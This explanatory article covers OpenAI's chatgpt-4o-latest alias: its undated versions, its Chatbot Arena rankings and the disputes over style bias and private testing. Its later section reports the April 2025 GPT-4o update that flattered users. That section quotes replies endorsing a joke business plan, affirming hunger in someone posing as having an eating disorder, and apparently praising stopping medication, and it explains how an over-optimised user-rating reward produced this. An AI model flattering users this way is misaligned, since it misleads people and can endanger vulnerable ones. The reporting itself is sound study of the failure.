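# chatgpt-4o-latest: OpenAI's continuously updated ChatGPT model, its Chatbot Arena rankings and the sycophantic update of April 2025

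## What chatgpt-4o-latest was and how it changed

chatgpt-4o-latest was a model name that OpenAI offered to software developers from August 2024 to February 2026. A program that called this name got its answer from whichever version of GPT-4o OpenAI was then running in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a large language model that takes in text and images and produces text. The public used it in ChatGPT, on a website or in an app. Developers used it through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), a service through which their own software sends text to a model and receives the answer. They pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.

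The GPT-4o in ChatGPT soon diverged from the version developers normally used through the API. OpenAI kept revising the ChatGPT version, mostly through post-training, which takes place after the base model is built and shapes how it answers. *OpenAI: ChatGPT-4o*, a description of the model by the reseller OpenRouter, attributes the difference to additional reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that uses people's judgements of answers.

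Developers who called chatgpt-4o-latest got ChatGPT's model without its system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before a user's conversation) or its tools, such as web search and image generation. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT behaved by editing the system prompt alone, as it did on 12 May 2025 to make sure that GPT-4o called the image tool when a user wanted a picture. That edit was of no use to developers because the API version had no image tool.

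### Alias and dated snapshot

A dated snapshot is a fixed model version with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *LLM 0.22, the annotated release notes* that OpenAI's technical staff had confirmed that they do not change the model behind such a name. A developer who calls a snapshot in December and again in June gets the same model, though the wording of its answers can still vary between calls.

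An alias is a name that points to a version the provider can replace without changing the name. Plain gpt-4o was also an alias, but a fairly harmless one because it always pointed to a dated snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, the model's page in the developer documentation, shows gpt-4o pointing to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and lists two other snapshots, from May and November 2024, that developers could call by name. OpenAI left the alias on the August snapshot even after the November one came out. According to OpenAI's *Models*, a documentation page from late 2024, the API's response named the exact version that produced the answer, and developers could keep using a fixed version for at least three months after OpenAI introduced its successor.

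On the same page, OpenAI excluded chatgpt-4o-latest from the three-month promise. It also published no dated snapshots of the model. OpenAI's documentation page for the alias, *ChatGPT-4o*, lists only one available version, chatgpt-4o-latest. Developers calling the alias therefore received the current ChatGPT version, but they had no dated name to record and could not request the previous version.

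### Specification and intended use

OpenAI's API *Changelog* for 15 August 2024 introduces chatgpt-4o-latest as a "dynamic model" that would point to the latest GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It could handle 128,000 tokens of context, which included the conversation so far and its answer, and each answer was limited to 16,384 tokens. Ordinary GPT-4o had the same limits and cost less.

| | chatgpt-4o-latest | gpt-4o |
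|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Output, per million tokens | $15.00 | $10.00 |
| Function calling | No | Yes |
| Structured outputs | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Dated snapshots | None | Three, all from 2024 |

At those prices, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output cost 6.5 cents through the alias and 3.5 cents through gpt-4o. The alias also lacked function calling, structured outputs and fine-tuning. Function calling lets a model ask the developer's software to run a named operation, such as looking up an order. Structured outputs force an answer into a data format the developer specifies, and fine-tuning is further training on the developer's own examples. Most commercial software built on language models uses at least one of these features, so their absence suggests that OpenAI did not have the developers of such software in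 mind.

In its model list, OpenAI recommended other models for most integrations and invited developers to use chatgpt-4o-latest "to test our latest improvements for chat use cases". The technology news site Neowin (2024) reported at launch that the model was for research and evaluation only, and that OpenAI still pointed most API users to gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenRouter's description includes a stronger warning from OpenAI, that the name was unsuited to production because OpenAI might remove it or redirect it to another model. OpenAI did not back these warnings with lower rate limits. The alias had the same limits as gpt-4o, up to 10,000 requests a minute for the largest customers, which is ample for a commercial product.

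There was demand for such a name. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Which difference between Chatgpt-4o-latest vs gpt-4o?*, one developer guessed that it gave access to ChatGPT's current model, "something that many have been asking for". Another said it seemed to point to the original May 2024 snapshot. That was probably wrong, since Neowin reported that a new model had been running in ChatGPT since the previous week. But the developer had no dated name to check against.

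### The versions

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log on the company's help site, list five updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two unnamed models' answers, listed successive versions separately, each with a date in its label. Several reached first place. The Arena's dates can differ by a few days from those in the notes.

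| OpenAI's note | Arena label | What OpenAI said had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | ChatGPT-4o-latest (2024-08-08) | ChatGPT users "tend to prefer" it; no specific changes given |
| 3 September 2024 | ChatGPT-4o-latest (2024-09-03) | Better at using uploaded files and at saving key parts of a conversation to memory |
| 20 November 2024 | ChatGPT-4o-latest (2024-11-20) | More natural writing, better fitted to its audience; more thorough work with uploaded files |
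| 29 January 2025 | ChatGPT-4o-latest (2025-01-29) | Training data up to June 2024 instead of November 2023; better at images, mathematics, science and coding; more emoji |
| 27 March 2025 | ChatGPT-4o-latest (2025-03-26) | Better at detailed instructions and requested formats; cleaner code; slightly more concise, with fewer emoji and less layered formatting |

OpenAI opened the August note, the oddest of the five, with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", in quotation marks. It then admitted that it could not say exactly how the new answers differed from the old. The company wrote that it would have liked to, but that "figuring out how to granularly benchmark and communicate model behavior improvements" was ongoing research. It did have evidence from experiments and user feedback that people tended to prefer the new version.

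Users guessed at what had changed. Digital Trends' *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) described one person's guess that the model had gained a new multi-step way of reasoning, but an OpenAI spokesperson denied this. Others thought the pictures it made had improved.

The later notes are more informative, though uneven. In January 2025 OpenAI named the academic tests on which the model had improved, including GPQA (hard science questions) and MATH. It also said that GPT-4o was now "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji, particularly if the user used them too, and asked for feedback. Two months later it listed fewer emoji among the improvements, without explaining the reversal. The model's tone, as well as its competence, could change within a single quarter while its name stayed the same.

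Only the March note mentions chatgpt-4o-latest. For the other four dates, the evidence that an update to ChatGPT also changed the API model is OpenAI's statement that the alias followed ChatGPT. November is a partial exception to the lack of dated versions. OpenAI released gpt-4o-2024-11-20 in the API on the day it updated ChatGPT, but did not say in either announcement whether it was the same model as the one in ChatGPT.

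The dates when OpenAI moved the alias to new versions are also uncertain. On 17 February 2025 Willison wrote that chatgpt-4o-latest had been upgraded the week before, but OpenAI's release notes contain no GPT-4o entry between 29 January and 27 March. The model Willison tried was very chatty, used many emoji, and gave July 2024 as the end of its training data, which is close to OpenAI's description of the January version. OpenAI may have moved the alias about two weeks after updating ChatGPT, or it may have changed the model again without a release note. OpenAI's specification for the alias still listed October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff even after the January update had moved it to June 2024.

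### The cost of a moving name

A published result for "chatgpt-4o-latest" needs a date to identify which version was tested, and even a date is sometimes not enough, as the confusion over February 2025 shows. Suppose one research group measured in February 2025 how often the model agreed with a user's mistaken claim, and a second group asked the same questions in April and got a different rate. If both had used a dated snapshot, the second group could look for the cause in chance or a difference in method. With the alias, the model might also have changed, and neither group could test for this because nobody outside OpenAI could still call the February version.

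Products built on the alias had a similar problem. A customer-service assistant could have started using more emoji early in 2025 and fewer from late March without its owner changing any code. If the owner had written instructions in February to limit emoji, those instructions would have applied to a different model by April.

In February 2025 Willison contrasted the chatgpt-4o-latest alias with OpenAI's dated model names, writing that it could change without warning and did not appear to have release notes. When the March version arrived, Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, called the announcement, a post on Twitter, "somewhat frustrating" and the alias "risky to build software against". He thought the news belonged in the API changelog.

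His claim about release notes was a little too strong, since OpenAI did describe the January and March updates at some length on its help site. But those notes were about ChatGPT, and developers had no particular reason to look there. He was right about the changelog, where OpenAI recorded no change to the alias between the launch entry and August 2025, even though it told developers in *Backward compatibility*, a passage in its API reference, to expect changes in behaviour between snapshots and promised to communicate them in the changelog.

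OpenAI had told developers to build on something else, which is a reasonable defence against complaints from businesses that relied on the alias anyway. The defence is much weaker for researchers, who were the alias's intended audience and need repeatable results more than most. They couldn't simply switch to a snapshot, because it might behave differently from the model the public was using, which was often the one they wanted to study. OpenAI could have served both needs by giving each ChatGPT version a dated name and pointing the alias to the newest, much as it already did with gpt-4o.

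### The dated version that OpenAI promised

On 27 March 2025 OpenAI promised to bring the new improvements to "a dated model in the API in the coming weeks", and Willison welcomed the plan. According to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, the model would be named "gpt-4o-2025-XX" and would include some of the improvements in ChatGPT.

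OpenAI does not seem to have released the promised model. Its model list, as it stood after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, includes GPT-4o variants for audio and web search dated 2025, but only the three 2024 snapshots of the general text model. The changelog has no entry for a newer snapshot in the months after the promise.

Eighteen days after the March note, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers instead. It came with a dated snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and OpenAI advertised gains in coding and in following instructions, two of the areas it had stressed in March. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it had gradually incorporated many of these improvements into the latest GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It did not say that GPT-4.1 was the dated model it had promised.

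GPT-4.1 plausibly took that model's place for developers. It cost less than gpt-4o, at $2 and $8 per million tokens, and accepted up to a million tokens of context. But it was a different model, so developers could not use it to see what ChatGPT had been like in March 2025. In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT as a separate choice alongside GPT-4o, for paying users who wanted help with code. OpenAI's launch figures do not measure the gap between GPT-4.1 and the March 2025 model, because they used the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 33.2% for that snapshot.

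The gap mattered again when OpenAI withdrew the alias, which it shut down on 17 February 2026 according to its *Deprecations* page. In the forum post *GPT4o: The right to continuity*, a developer who had built an application with long-term memory around the model asked OpenAI to freeze the last version as a snapshot, because the 2024 snapshots were "clearly not the same".

OpenAI still offers a name that points to ChatGPT's current model, now called chat-latest, and still recommends other models for production. It now lists updates in the changelog, most recently on 24 November 2026, though it did not say there how the model's answers had changed.

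## How Chatbot Arena ranked the model, and how much style counted

Chatbot Arena provides the fullest public evidence of how people compared the versions of chatgpt-4o-latest with one another and with rival models. LMSYS, a research organisation, launched the site in April 2023. The site later became a company named LMArena, now called Arena.

### From votes to a score

Arena visitors type their own questions and choose the better of two answers from unnamed models. They can also call a tie or mark both as bad, and they see the models' names only after voting. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024. Their conversations averaged 1.3 turns (a turn is one message and its answer), so most voters were judging a single reply from each model.

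Ranking models by the share of votes they won would favour any model that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each language model one number for its strength, ξ, and predicts votes from the differences:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

The fitting is a logistic regression, which finds the strengths that make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of appearing. Arena then multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a step it describes as purely cosmetic. On this published scale the curve uses powers of 10, as in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena*, the post that introduced the ratings:

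$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In August 2024 chatgpt-4o-latest had a Chatbot Arena score of 1314, 17 points above the next model. That lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 52.4% (1/(1 + 10^(−17/400))) against that model, excluding ties. A 100-point lead would correspond to 64%.

Leads of this size can be smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which the Arena's ranking method partly accounted for. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place.

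### The model's rankings

In August 2024 LMSYS included a model called "anonymous-chatbot" in its battles for a week. The site routinely uses such codenames. LMArena tells users that AI companies test many variations before a release, and that a codenamed model gets a public score only if the company releases it and it meets the site's policy. After more than 11,000 votes, LMSYS revealed that "anonymous-chatbot" was the new ChatGPT model and ranked it first, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard with its new model* (2024). It overtook an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose Arena lead Google had mentioned at a product launch the day before.

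OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, took first place in September, and Google's Gemini-Exp-1114 led in mid-November. On 20 November, the ChatGPT model returned to the top with a score of 1361, after another week as "anonymous-chatbot" and more than 8,000 votes. Neowin reported that day that the model's creative-writing score had risen from 1365 to 1402. By the formula above, the new version would beat the old one in about 55% of decided votes on creative writing. Google retook the lead within about a day with another Gemini model (Willison, 2024, *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121*).

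Willison wrote that the March 2025 version entered in second place, behind Gemini 2.5. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* still showed it tied for second, with a score of 1440 from 40,052 votes, 11 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two months earlier. GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting shared second place, but the chat version of GPT-5 ranked tenth.

Arena (2026) ranked the March 2025 version 101st of 427 models on 22 November 2026, when the leading model had 1,527 points. It was still ahead of several later OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, in 108th place, and the GPT-5 chat model, in 126th. The gaps may be tiny, because Arena now gives every model its own rank, even where two have the same rounded score. The ranking also measures which answers visitors prefer when they ask their own questions, so a higher rank doesn't make a model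 the better choice for every task. Few people would choose the March 2025 model over GPT-5.2 for difficult mathematics, for example.

The rise from 1314 to 1440 doesn't measure how much the model improved, because only differences between models on the same leaderboard are meaningful. Adding the same number to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which goes back to July 2025, lists no change to the scale but several to the method. In July 2025 the site began discarding many repeats of very common prompts, which removed around 10% of votes, and gave more weight to models with fewer battles. By August 2025 it also seems to have been adjusting its main text scores for style by default.

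Voters' standards were changing as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, which is some reassurance about the rankings because they depend on relative judgements.

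### Length and formatting

Many people suspected that Arena voters preferred long, neatly formatted answers whether or not they were better. LMSYS investigated in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an analysis from shortly after the August 2024 win. It added four measures of style to the regression: the length of the answer and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The new formula was

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

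Here β is a model's strength after the adjustment, z holds the four style differences between the two answers, and γ holds the weight of each difference. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total. For length, it subtracted one answer's token count from the other's and divided by their sum, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a very small one (0.02).

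Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

LMSYS wrote that it normalised the features but did not say how, so converting the length weight into Arena points requires an assumption. If LMSYS scaled them in the usual way, so that one unit is one standard deviation (the typical spread across battles), then an answer longer by one standard deviation gained about 43 points, two and a half times the lead chatgpt-4o-latest had in August. Between two otherwise equal models, the longer answer would win 56% of decided votes.

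The adjustment did not cost the model first place, though it moved some others a long way.

| Model | Rank before | Rank after adjusting for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small and cheap model, had been tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users considered much stronger. Controlling for style separated them by seven places. On the Arena's harder prompts, it moved chatgpt-4o-latest from sole first place to a three-way tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini model. In November, the new version also ranked first with style control, according to Neowin.

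So length and markdown do not explain all of the model's lead, but they may explain part of it. LMSYS published only the ranks in this comparison, and a model can lose points and keep its rank.

### Tone and emoji

The four measures did not cover tone or emoji, which OpenAI adjusted between versions. Arena later added an emoji count and a rating of each model's tone, from very negative to very positive. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assigned the ratings, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and classify only the chatbot's tone.

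Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Arena did not discuss chatgpt-4o-latest, so the analysis is evidence of what voters liked but does not establish how much this model gained from its tone.

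Both analyses are observational, as their authors acknowledge. Nobody took the same answer, made it longer or more cheerful, and showed the two versions to voters at random. A longer answer may win because it explains the reasoning, in which case adjusting for length takes away credit the model deserved. A model may also be friendlier when answering easy questions, which it gets right. On the other hand, a regression cannot adjust for a feature that nobody has measured, and neither analysis included agreement with the user, which a voter could easily mistake for quality.

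LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, which would settle a good deal of this.

### The benchmark results of November 2024

The day after the November win, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, announced that the new GPT-4o had done materially worse on its tests than the August release. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024) reported that the model's score on the firm's overall quality index had fallen from 77 to 71, level with GPT-4o mini. Its output speed had more than doubled, from 80 tokens a second to about 180. The firm concluded that OpenAI had probably switched to a smaller model, and advised developers to test the new version carefully before moving to it.

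OpenAI's own *simple-evals* figures also show a decline on science and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a much smaller decline.

| Tester | Test | August 2024 snapshot | November 2024 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | GPQA Diamond (science) | 51% | 39% |
| Artificial Analysis | MATH | 78% | 69% |
| OpenAI | GPQA | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| OpenAI | MATH | 75.9% | 68.5% |
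| OpenAI | MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.7% | 85.7% |
| Epoch AI | GPQA Diamond (science) | 49% | 48% |
| Epoch AI | MATH Level 5 (hardest problems) | 53% | 50% |

Epoch AI's overall index puts the November snapshot slightly higher than its predecessor. *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* gives a score of 129, and *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* gives 127. But the index is weak evidence of an improvement, because the two entries show largely different sets of tests and the November snapshot scored lower on the two in the table. The decline in mathematics looks real, since all three testers found one and OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it. The size of the drop on science questions is much less clear, with estimates of 12, 7 and 1 points.

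Nobody outside OpenAI has established that the Arena's entry and the snapshot are the same model. Unless they are, it doesn't follow that OpenAI made the model more pleasant and less capable, and that Arena voters rewarded the change. That would be a striking result, particularly because the model also rose from fourth to third on the Arena's mathematics ranking.

The testers in the table measured dated snapshots, while the Arena's entry was labelled ChatGPT-4o-latest. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the price of gpt-4o-2024-11-20, not the higher price of the alias. Neowin reported that OpenAI had released one new model under both names, but TestingCatalog's *macOS ChatGPT app updated alongside new OpenAI 4o model for creative writing* (2024) reported that the version in ChatGPT was a different model from the one in the API.

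Two GPT-4o models from the same month had differed before. In August 2024, the Arena listed chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 separately, and voters ranked them first and seventh. The two November models are probably closely related, since they share a date, but the benchmark results can only suggest that the Arena's winner had become worse at science and mathematics.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

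In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models and argued that the Arena favoured a few large companies. Several of the authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

Singh and colleagues' main charge was that companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Every score contains some luck, so the best of several scores will be higher on average than a single score, even when the variants are identical. To test this, they submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

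LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that keeps the higher score is exploiting that noise. More convincingly, LMArena calculated that choosing the best of 50 tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in after release. It also said that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. The simulation is a poor guide. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, though more variants should produce a larger gain.

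Much of the most damaging evidence concerns Meta. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants in the month before Llama 4's release. Willison's *12 posts tagged "lm-arena"* quotes a separate statement from April 2025, in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". OpenAI's entry, by contrast, was at least nominally the model that ChatGPT's users and API customers were getting.

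The evidence against OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI tested under a codename before both of its 2024 wins, and LMArena confirmed that its announced scores used to include votes from the start of such testing. But Singh and colleagues collected their data on private variants between January and March 2025, after those wins. They also pointed to a week in November 2024 when the lead changed three times, and argued that a company could hardly top the table twice in a week without testing several variants at once. However, Google was the company that topped it twice that week.

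LMArena said it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This implies about three to five for OpenAI. If OpenAI tested a similar number in 2024, choosing the top scorer would probably have added less than 11 points by chance to scores based on 8,000 or 11,000 votes, too little to explain all of the 17-point lead in August.

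OpenAI benefited from how often the site showed its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that the company received 20.4% of all Arena data, slightly more than Google, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. LMSYS (2024) had published a policy that let providers receive data from battles involving their own models.

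When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed prompts, so it does not measure how people would vote. Neither side produced evidence that OpenAI had trained chatgpt-4o-latest on Arena battles.

In September 2025 LMArena began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the release. This addresses luck, but it doesn't stop a company from testing several truly different variants and choosing the one voters like best. LMArena considers such selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is true only to the extent that voters prefer better answers, and the results on length and tone give some reason to doubt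 that they do. The same doubt applies to ratings from ChatGPT's own users, which OpenAI used in training the April 2025 update.

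## How the April 2025 update became sycophantic and passed review

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its release note, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive in conversation. Over the weekend, users posted screenshots of the chatbot praising almost anything they told it. This behavior is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

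One Reddit user described a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, according to the title of the user's post, recommended putting $30,000 into it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes the reply, which also praised the user's planning of production, safety and marketing. In a more serious case, a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), which credits the exchange to Bloomberg. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that BBC News described a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication.

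These answers are poor evidence of how often the model behaved this way, because people shared them for their shock value and at least one came from a prompt meant to trap the model. But OpenAI did not dispute the complaint. It wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### What changed in training

OpenAI published two explanations of the failure. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) briefly attributes it to too much focus on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the training step by step.

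OpenAI first trains a base model with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Another signal is whether the answer follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI also has to decide how much weight to give each signal.

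For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measures or how much weight it gave the new one.

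An invented example shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose training adds an answer's score on the primary signal to its user-rating score multiplied by a weight *w*.

| Invented scores | Primary signal | User ratings | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.14 |

The flattering answer wins when 0.6 + 0.9*w* is greater than 0.8 + 0.4*w*, which is when *w* is above 0.4. The primary signal gives the honest answer the same higher score whatever the weight, but the flattering answer can still win if someone at the company sets the weight of the ratings a little too high.

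Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about post-training, suggested in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had trained a reward model (a second model that scores answers) to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. He suggested that this reward model had "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against". If so, training would have kept raising the predicted ratings after the answers had stopped improving. Lambert inferred this from outside OpenAI, but his account fits what the company published.

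It is less clear how new this use of thumbs ratings was. On 29 April OpenAI said it regularly used the ratings to teach its models, but three days later it called them an "additional reward signal" in this update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI may have used them earlier to select training examples and only in this update as a direct reward, but it has not said so.

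OpenAI attributed a smaller role to memory and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined with the other changes. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. It did not explain how fresher data might have contributed.

No published evidence links Chatbot Arena votes to this update. In both of its explanations, OpenAI refers to feedback from ChatGPT's own users and doesn't mention the Arena. However, ChatGPT users who click a thumb and Arena voters both judge answers to their own prompts, which John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder quoted by Lambert, thought probably leads to sycophancy. The Arena's finding that very positive answers tend to win is consistent with his view, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained the April model.

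### The review

OpenAI checked each candidate model in four ways before release. It ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old, and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

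The offline evaluations of the April model generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested users liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh the good test results against a few testers' unease. It released the update because of the results, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

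The A/B test was a particularly weak safeguard because it counted thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a more flattering model does better in both training and the test. The test could have shown that users disliked the new version, but it was very unlikely to detect flattery that they liked.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that engineers had made many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. One of these, which came to be called HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, whereas OpenAI had mentioned only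 "usage patterns". By April 2025, according to the article, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure for the product team.

The two accounts differ most on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy and they found it anyway, but OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" would then understate a fairly specific warning. The employees are anonymous, and the article places the channel before the launch decision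 without giving a date.

Lambert sympathised with OpenAI because it probably had hundreds of measurements in the model's favour, and researchers learn to trust measurements over hunches. This describes the pressure fairly, but OpenAI had less excuse than it suggests. OpenAI's own Model Spec listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out that its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

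Some people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep people using it. Lambert disagreed, and wrote that people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies did not have user retention "remotely on their radar". The people who trained the model may not have been thinking about retention, but according to employees' accounts reported by the Times, the figures for daily return helped HH win.

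### The rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update in ChatGPT |
| 27 April, late at night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published its first explanation |
| 2 May | Published its second, longer explanation |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted almost immediately that the new version "glazes too much" (flatters too much), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The rollback reached free users first and paying users later on 29 April.

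OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the sycophancy, although it had seemed a likely cause, particularly after an OpenAI employee blamed the system message for unintended effects. Other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt long before the problem appeared. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully (VentureBeat, 2025).

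Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names the November 2024 snapshot, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries name a version from late March 2025, known internally as GG. The second is more likely, because OpenAI said it had returned to the previous version of GPT-4o and the Times had sources inside the company. Altman's complaint about sycophancy covered "the last couple of" updates, so GG was not free of the problem either. OpenAI kept GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

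### Whether the update reached the API

The alias chatgpt-4o-latest would have been the natural way for outsiders to examine the update. Because the alias left out ChatGPT's system prompt, a researcher could have sent it thousands of prompts to check whether the flattery came from the model's training.

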